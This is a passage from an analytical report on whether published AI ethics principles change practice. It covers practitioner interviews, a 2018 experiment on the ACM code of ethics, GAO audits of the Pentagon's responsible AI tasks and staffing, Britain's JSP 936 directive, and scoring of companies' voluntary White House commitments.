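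The sample probably leaned towards people who believed in the principles, since Kelley first contacted the banks' AI ethics leaders and asked them to suggest colleagues. Some interviewees were still cynical. A manager in Canada said of the bank's publicity for its principles that "it's a signal and it's not effective". A manager in Britain complained that people used the principles as "an excuse not to do something". The manager meant this as a criticism, but it is one of the few hints in the interviews that a principle had stopped anyone from doing anything.

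### What policy staff could name

Government principles usually reach engineers through officials, so it matters whether officials know them. Weichert and colleagues interviewed 15 Americans who had trained as scientists or engineers and dealt with AI policy in their daily work. They recruited participants through the alumni of a science policy fellowship and personal referrals, and finished the interviews before October 2023. The paper's stated interest is how such people engage with ethics policies day to day, but it analyses only the answers to one question, which asked what efforts to make AI ethical participants knew of and who was behind them, so its results are about awareness more than use.

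Thirteen of the 15 were generally familiar with such efforts, but only nine named or described a specific document. They mentioned 21 documents, 14 of which came up only once, and one person accounted for ten. Five people mentioned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, four the EU AI Act, four NIST's risk framework, and two the OECD's principles. One mentioned the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, but nobody named its five principles. A NIST employee hoped the agency would develop a framework for thinking about AI, although it had already published one.

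A document may still affect officials' work after they have forgotten it. An official may check a system for bias because a form requires it, without knowing which principle the form is based on. One interviewee described the Pentagon carrying out its policy by controlling access to sensitive data and checking that systems work. This account is better evidence that the policy is used than an official remembering its title would be.

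### More awareness, but little time or training

Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI had grown. Many studies from 2019 to 2022 included developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, while participants in later studies could usually say why these mattered. Most such comparisons involve different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners felt that others were taking AI ethics more seriously than before. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, so published principles were not the only possible cause.

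The review contains some evidence that voluntary principles can reach their audience. Practitioners in Australia said their awareness came partly from the government's eight AI ethics principles, which carried no penalty. Practitioners in Europe more often credited the EU's data protection law.

Staff who knew about the principles did not always have the time or skill to apply them. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work, and more than 120 reported that staff lacked the necessary expertise or training. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Their systems may have been no fairer as a result.

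Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. The discouraging findings are still fairly credible, because a technology company gains little from reporting that its industry neglects this work.

Smaller studies suggest that binding rules are important. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, surveyed or interviewed 34 AI practitioners about why they cared whether AI was trustworthy. The two most common reasons were avoiding legal violations and improving the quality of the product. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and 51 survey responses, concluded that companies were not doing enough to build ethical guidelines into everyday development.

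Researchers can study what people write at work instead of relying on what they say about themselves. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) analysed 40,079 files that developers had written to instruct AI coding agents, programs that write and edit software. About 39% contained statements related to ethics. In a closer reading of 702 passages, accountability mostly meant that the agent should stop and ask a person for approval. Fairness mainly meant making software accessible to disabled people and adapting it for other languages and countries. None of the passages dealt with discrimination, which is central to most published principles on fairness. But the developers may have written the rules out of ordinary caution rather than because of any principle, and the count does not show whether the agents obeyed.

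### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) directly tested whether a code of ethics affects people's decisions. The code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, and covers software in general, not only AI.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that it was based on strong ethical standards. In each of the same 11 situations, participants then chose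 between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The researchers took most of the situations from dilemmas that programmers had posted online and from an older study. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less during official tests than on the road. Another resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo.

| Choice | Group | With the code | Without the code |
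|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Write software that evades a test | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result held when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company. Forty per cent of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software.

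However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a question on intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same answer, but this 21-point gap was not statistically significant after a correction for testing 11 situations. Even without the correction, the groups were so small that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap among professionals only if it was about 26 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten, though such a code would be well worth having.

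The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general reminder about ethics. A group with no reminder might have behaved worse. Participants reported what they would do, without a deadline or manager pressuring them to act differently.

McNamara and colleagues adapted the method for their 2018 experiment from a 1998 experiment by Cleek and Leonard on business students, which also found no significant effect. Several studies in other fields did find fewer unethical decisions where there was a code of ethics. Nobody appears to have directly repeated the 2018 experiment.

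### Stories of harm

In a side result of the 2018 experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the situation they read would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers had not assigned anyone to know about the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more careful. But the result suggests that a real example can influence people more than a rule.

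Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), tested a related idea with random assignment. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation with an active AI governance team. Staff mostly ignored its templates, and one team filled them in after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible ethical concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

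The researchers then asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects, using two sections of Microsoft's assessment form. Everyone completed the first section unaided. For the second, they read AI-generated stories about harm from their own system. Some got plain stories and others got vivid ones with surprising and severe consequences.

People who read vivid stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second section, up from 5.4 on the first, and identified an average of 2.3 harms, up from 1.3. Those who read plain stories spent only slightly longer on the second section, 8.3 minutes compared with 7.5, and identified slightly fewer harms. Practice on the first section cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups had it. But the sample was small, and identifying a harm on a form is only a first step towards fixing it. A follow-up survey two months later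 relied on participants' own reports and could not establish lasting change.

Both groups had the same form, so the same written requirement can produce very different amounts of effort depending on what comes with it. This fits Kelley's interviews, in which employees wanted training as well as the principles.

### What a better test would look like

Kelley's interviews and the 2018 experiment are compatible. The interviews describe principles used alongside managers, training and panels, so they cannot separate the effect of the text from other influences. The experiment tested the text without the training, incentives and penalties that might make it work. Both are consistent with the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, in which codes of conduct worked only with enforcement and a supportive culture.

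An organisation could test principles with and without enforcement when it introduces new ones. If it had 60 teams building AI, it could give 20 the text alone, 20 the text and a reviewer who can stop a project, and 20 nothing until the following year. After 12 months it could count how many systems each group had tested, changed or cancelled. Comparing the first two groups would show what enforcement adds, and comparing the first and third would show what the text does alone.

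An experiment on wording would be simpler but need more people. Researchers could give some procurement officers the principle "avoid unintended bias" and others "minimize unintended bias", then describe the same flawed system to all of them and ask whether they would approve it. Detecting a shift from 50% approval to 60% would take nearly 400 officers in each group, more than twice the number of people in McNamara and colleagues' whole study.

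### Why a small edit can still matter

If a whole code of ethics did not detectably change what developers said they would do, replacing one word in a principle is unlikely to change much directly. An engineer who reads "minimize" will probably do the same work as one who reads "avoid". An edit matters mainly when someone uses the new wording to write a rule, a contract or an audit question.

The Pentagon changed "robustness" to "effectiveness" in its AI principles. Few engineers will test a system differently because they have read either word, but an official who turns the principle into a test plan may now require tests only on a practice range. If a contract repeats that narrower requirement, the supplier can meet it in full and still deliver a system that fails in battle.

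Edits to principles also have more effect when a binding text refers to them. For example, a change to the Pentagon's five principles also changes what its directive on autonomous weapons requires. The word "significantly" in Australia's voluntary principles limits few people's rights while no law relies on it. It would matter much more if a later government copied the sentence into an act of parliament, because an insurer could then argue in court that a $40 rise in a customer's premium was not significant.

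## Audits of whether adopted principles are carried out

An auditor decides what evidence would prove that an organisation kept a promise, then looks for it. Audits can establish what a whole organisation did, whereas interviews and experiments reveal what individual developers think or would do. The best audits of AI principles cover armed forces and government agencies, because official inspectors can request their documents and usually get them.

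The strongest audit is a review of responsible AI in the Pentagon that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had requested it two years earlier. GAO compared the Pentagon's work with its own guidance, so the Pentagon could not object that the auditors had used a critic's standards.

### How five principles became 64 tasks

GAO traced the documents in which the Pentagon had turned its five principles into tasks that an office could complete, because nobody can tell whether an armed force is "equitable" by inspecting it.

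The Deputy Secretary's memorandum of May 2021 set six "foundational tenets", covering governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the development and buying of AI products, the requirements those products must meet, cooperation with allies and other outsiders, and the workforce. The department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, published in June 2022, divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and assigned them to particular offices. According to GAO, the department's components, such as the military services and defence agencies, completed one of the first tasks by appointing or hiring people to lead on responsible AI.

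The principles describe what AI should be like, while the tenets describe what the department should do. The principle on reliability, for example, calls for testing throughout a system's life, and the tenet on trust calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring. The plan then turns the tenets into tasks to produce tools and procedures. An auditor can easily check whether a procedure exists, but the Pentagon could finish all 64 tasks and still field an unreliable system if the procedures were poor. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends.

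The Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance for the whole department, but each component has to carry out its own tasks and find the people and resources for them, so a task may be assigned without a budget. The final plan came out about eight months after the memorandum's October 2021 deadline.

### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pentagon's responsible AI plan came out, the Chief Digital and AI Office's own records listed 29 of its 64 tasks as incomplete. The other 35, or 55%, were finished. These figures come from GAO's findings, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

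In April 2026 the Pentagon was roughly where it had planned to be 18 months earlier in carrying out its management plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post that compares GAO's figures with the plan, gives the targets as 56% of tasks finished by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of September 2026. To reach the last target, the department would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about five months.

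The percentage gives every task equal weight, although appointing an official is much easier than building a testing framework. Bureaucracy Times also reports that GAO found the office tracked finished tasks but had developed no measure of responsible AI itself. Even a score of 100% would not have shown the Secretary whether the Pentagon's AI had become more reliable or easier to understand.

A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts in the office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before then, according to GAO, the office's head had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The people responsible for the principles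 therefore lost their direct line to the Deputy Secretary, the post whose holder at the time had signed the tenets' founding memorandum.

Coordination also broke down for a time. The Responsible AI Working Council, which the 2021 memorandum established, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what other components were doing.

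The council still has no charter, so it has no written rule on how often to meet and could stop meeting for more than half a year without violating one. GAO warned that it could lapse again. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board had recommended a senior committee reporting to the Deputy Secretary, but the department ended up with a working-level group.

These findings are more convincing than most criticism of the Pentagon because they come largely from its own records and officials. An office has little reason to exaggerate its empty posts or missed meetings to a congressional auditor, although it might do so to get a bigger budget.

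### Ten projects

GAO also asked ten of the department's components, including its five military services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports the main answers.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| The tenet on governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
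| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some and four had not |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous and three did not know |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |

The components had done most to create bodies and write guidance, and less where the tenets would have affected a particular project. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that organisations usually set up a committee before it can do anything.

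A project without matching requirements may still be well made. Its team could have demanded 99% accuracy without reading the tenets, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring are harder to excuse. A team might have a reason to decide against continuous monitoring, such as a system that never changes, but one that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not assigned the job, and errors that appear only in use could go unnoticed.

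Two of the obstacles that components reported would remain even if everyone wanted to follow the principles. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force reported that suppliers did not disclose enough about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. The Pentagon's traceable principle calls for transparent and auditable methods, so the department may be unable to follow it for some products unless its contracts require suppliers to disclose more.

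GAO warned that the ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen ten projects at random and found four without matching requirements, the share across the department could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%. The answers may also be too favourable because they came from officials involved in the projects, and the answers cannot show how well the systems worked.

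Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the tenets had never been binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, not a department instruction. An official who ignored the tenets was therefore not breaking an order in the ordinary sense, which helps explain why four teams could tell an auditor that their requirements did not match the tenets without admitting to misconduct.

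### Britain's binding directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) took the step that the Pentagon had not. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal directive that sets out how staff are to apply the ministry's five principles. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, and defines both words at the start. The table compares it with the Pentagon's tenets and plan.

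| Part of an operational commitment | Pentagon | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An office for each task | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each organisation |
| Resources | Each component finds its own | Heads of organisations must ensure these officers have enough |
| Check | A count of finished tasks | A yearly statement backed by auditable evidence |
| Consequence | No penalty in the 2021 memorandum | Work on a system must halt if its ethical risks are unacceptable |

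On paper, the British directive comes close to a full operational commitment. Each main part of the ministry must send its yearly statement to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. An organisation can approve projects with "minor" or "moderate" ethical risks itself, but those with "severe" or "critical" risks need approval from the same official or, in exceptional cases, from ministers.

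The rating depends on the risk that remains after a team has taken precautions, assuming they work as intended. For example, a team might judge that software for identifying vehicles would pose a severe risk on its own but only a moderate one if an operator checks every result. The team could then get approval within its own organisation. If operators in the field are too busy to check, the true risk is severe, and the senior officials who should have decided would never have seen the project.

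The directive is also less strict about independent checks than about self-reporting. The yearly statements are compulsory, but large or risky projects only "should" have an independent check on ethics. The introductory note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. An organisation that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but it makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether an organisation is making progress or postponing the work.

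### What the British officers reported

MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) was the first public account of the yearly statements. By then 17 organisations, from the Army to the company Sheffield Forgemasters, had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry described its work as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority had not yet started using AI.

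Every statement identified a need for more skilled people, and the ministry called this the most significant challenge. Some officers relied on experts who had other main jobs, and larger organisations saw a need for dedicated teams. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms for AI suppliers. The Air Force's complaint to GAO about proprietary models suggests that American buyers need similar terms.

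The ministry is reporting on itself, and the summary omits the statements, the evidence behind them, and the number of systems tested, changed, delayed or rejected. It concludes that local handling of ethical risks varies but is appropriate, without enough detail for a reader to check. It also urges the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

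The unflattering parts of a self-report are usually the most believable. The reported shortage of skilled staff is somewhat less so, because an organisation that wants more money has a reason to report one. However, GAO found a similar shortage at the Pentagon by other means.

The British report praises its officers' "strong and nuanced understanding" of AI's benefits and risks, while the American one describes officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor a system. Comparing the reports' tone would be misleading, because the British forces may have done better or GAO, as an outside auditor, may have asked harder questions. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could settle this by putting GAO's questions to ten British projects.

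The ministry also has a panel of outside AI ethics experts, including critics. MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February, a gap about as long as the American council's. The ministry was reorganising and had not confirmed who would chair the panel. Members asked to meet more often and suggested publishing case studies of how the ministry had applied its principles. They also wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI.

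### American civilian agencies

Binding law does not guarantee compliance either. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University identified 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term. They searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one and could confirm fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that clearly used machine learning.

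The Stanford researchers could see only public information, so they would have counted an agency that wrote a plan but kept it internal as not having complied. Their figure is therefore a minimum for compliance. It is also a fair measure of openness, which several of the requirements were meant to promote.

GAO, which could question the agencies directly, found in a December 2023 audit that ten of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements it examined and 12 had met only some. It made 35 recommendations. The apparent improvement over the Stanford result does not show progress, because GAO counted agencies and the Stanford team counted requirements. GAO also identified a lack of government-wide guidance on buying and using AI. The Office of Management and Budget provided much of that guidance in a March 2024 memorandum.

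The number of rules has since grown. In September 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide requirements related to AI and ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on it. Officials from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the White House science office declined to meet GAO during that review, though the science office sent written comments. OMB writes the main rules on federal AI, so its refusal made it harder for Congress to learn how the rules were working.

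Agencies also had more AI to oversee. At 11 agencies that GAO reviewed, the number of reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, though some of the increase may come from better reporting. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal AI policies and had problems with budgets, technical resources and hiring.

Audits of single agencies reveal more ordinary gaps. FedScoop reports that GAO advised the Small Business Administration to write procedures for its list of AI uses, including who is responsible for it, and that the agency agreed. If nobody is responsible for the list, an agency can leave a system off by accident, and people outside the agency won't know to ask about it.

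One audit went beyond plans and lists to examine how the Department of Homeland Security managed an AI tool that detected personal information in cybersecurity data. GAO compared the department's work with 11 practices from GAO's framework for accountable AI. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully carried out four practices, partly carried out five and not carried out two. It had neither documented where the data behind the tool came from nor assessed whether they were reliable.

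This kind of audit is the most useful for judging principles because it can examine the work itself. For instance, if the data contained few foreign names, the tool might miss personal information about people with those names, and nobody could tell without a record of the data. A department can have this problem even if it has published an excellent principle on reliability. But such audits are slow, and GAO could not examine over a thousand systems one by one.

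Most existing audits predate April 2026, the budget office's deadline for agencies to meet its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. An audit counting the systems agencies have switched off and the waivers they have granted would show whether this requirement is enforced.

### What becomes of auditors' recommendations

GAO publishes recommendations to agencies, records whether they agree, and keeps each recommendation open until it has evidence of action. It cannot order an agency to act. Its influence comes from Congress, which can hold hearings, change the law or withhold money.

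Agencies seem more likely to carry out recommendations they can satisfy with a document than those that require staff. An earlier GAO audit asked the Pentagon to review its AI strategy regularly. The Chief Digital and AI Office issued guidance in March 2024 describing a yearly review, which GAO accepted as meeting the intent of its recommendation. Another audit asked the department to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information and the recommendation was still open.

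These are only two cases, and defining a workforce across an organisation of about three million people is hard. But both cases match the Pentagon's first response to its advisers, when it made the principles official within months but reported nothing on the costlier research. They also fit the British report, in which guidance and training had spread faster than skilled staff.

In October 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage in the Responsible AI Division. The department agreed to both recommendations by email but, according to Eisner, had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. A charter can be a few pages long, so it would be a bad sign if the council still lacked one by the summer of 2027. GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations,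 which suggests that the auditors did not expect agreement alone to be enough.

Audits can be limited by what agencies choose to record. In another audit, officials at four agencies, including the Pentagon, told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because no agency policy required them to collect any. Without a record of which contract terms failed, an agency cannot easily warn the next buyer, and an auditor cannot recover the information later.

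### Scoring companies on their promises

Companies have no equivalent of GAO. The nearest thing is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on whether they had kept promises they made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onward. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), helping people recognise AI-generated content, and reporting what models can and cannot do.

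The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection that matched the commitment, not that the company left its models unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep the details secret, since publishing them can help attackers. A careful company that publishes nothing would score worse than a careless one that publishes an impressive security page. The scores therefore measure both conduct and openness, like the Stanford count of federal requirements.

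A company could hire an outside firm to test its security and publish only the firm's conclusion, which weakens secrecy as an excuse for not disclosing more. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify. They also criticise the commitments as underspecified. A promise to invest in security, for example, leaves open how much to invest and which attackers to defend against, so a researcher has to choose a standard that the company never accepted.

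The comparison across companies is more useful than the totals. The 16 companies had signed much the same text under similar political pressure, so the text cannot explain why their scores differed widely. Company size might explain it, since a large company can afford a team to publish reports, and so might product type. Several signatories mainly sold software built on other companies' models, so some of the commitments made little sense for them.

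### Why so much remains undone

An organisation may implement its principles poorly because it adopted them mainly for show, lacked staff and money, lost momentum in a reorganisation, or had too little time. These causes can combine, but they call for different remedies. More money would help an office that cannot afford experts but would be wasted on one whose leaders do not want them.

Lack of time is a good explanation for Britain's record. The ministry published its directive in November 2024 and reported on it less than a year later, although MOD (2024) minutes show that it had already issued the text internally by May 2024. The explanation is much weaker for the Pentagon, which adopted its principles in 2020 and fell behind its own timetable. Its one real excuse is that ChatGPT appeared five months after the plan and created unexpected work.

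The Pentagon's council stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, the month of the reorganisation, so that change cannot have caused the pause. The reorganisation does help explain why officials did not expect to fill the empty posts in 2026. The 2022 reorganisation that created the Chief Digital and AI Office may also have slowed the plan in its first year. In Britain, the ministry's reform left the ethics panel without a confirmed chair.

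The lack of staff is the best-documented problem, reported by GAO, the British officers and civilian agencies. But vacancies can result from other problems as well as cause them. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023, so it had already accepted that the work needed ten people. If the office advertised the jobs and nobody suitable applied, the cause was a shortage of experts, but if it never advertised them, the cause was its leaders' preference for spending the money on something else.

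The evidence for symbolic adoption is mixed. The missing charter and the lack of any measure of responsible AI itself are what Meyer and Rowan would expect from an organisation that wants to look responsible without finding out whether it is. But an organisation that cared only about appearances would have been unwise to publish yearly targets that outsiders could see it miss. Nine of the ten components had also started to set up oversight bodies, and staff had built tools that brought little publicity.

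The Pentagon's change of leadership explains little of this. The council stopped meeting before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and GAO's survey ran from June to August of that year, months before Hegseth's AI strategy. That strategy puts speed first, which gives officials less reason to catch up. British leaders have also pushed for speed, but more gently. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and senior colleagues wrote to staff about the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries.

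A less sinister version of symbolic adoption seems to fit the Pentagon best. Its officials probably meant what they wrote, but responsible AI was nobody's most urgent job, so other work took priority whenever the two competed. Crilly and colleagues found the same muddling through in companies. The two versions can look identical from outside for years, and they leave the people affected by a faulty system equally badly off. The difference matters for the remedy, because a deadline and a budget could be enough for officials who already want to do the work.

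### Evidence that would separate the causes

Most of the evidence needed already exists in personnel files, meeting records and project documents. The table lists what an auditor could look for.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption for show | The unfinished tasks are mostly those that could delay a project | Staff have delayed or cancelled systems that failed a check |
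| Lack of staff and money | The office advertised posts and could not fill them | Leaders filled other AI posts in the same months |
| Reorganisation | Work slowed after each reorganisation and then recovered | Work had slowed before the reorganisation |
| Too little time | The number of finished tasks rises steadily | The number stays the same for a year or more |

The 64 tasks offer a particularly good test. A researcher could sort them into those that only produce a document, those that need many staff, and those that give someone the power to delay a project. The researcher would have to do this before knowing which 29 were unfinished. If the staff-heavy tasks were the ones left undone, the likely cause would be a shortage of people. If the Pentagon had finished the staff-heavy tasks but not those that let someone delay a project, its leaders probably did not want the constraint.

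Staffing records would also help, because the figure of three filled posts covers only one point in time. The division may never have had more than three people, or it may have had eight and lost five in 2025. Only the second history would suggest that the reorganisation or the new leadership reduced its staff. Auditors could also compare the division's hiring with that of teams whose job was to speed up the use of AI. If those teams kept hiring while seven responsible AI posts stayed empty, a general shortage of money or experts would not explain the difference.

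Some of the 17 British organisations have dedicated staff for responsible AI, while others rely on part-time help. If the ministry published how many systems each had checked and changed, researchers could test whether organisations with dedicated staff checked and changed more systems, after allowing for how much AI each uses. Organisations that care more about responsible AI may also be more likely to hire dedicated staff, so a stronger test would give such staff to some organisations, chosen at random, a year before the others.

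The most direct evidence that staff follow the principles would be a record of systems they changed, delayed or withdrew because of one. An empty record might only mean that every system passed, but it would be suspicious if hundreds had been checked, because new technology rarely works that well the first time.
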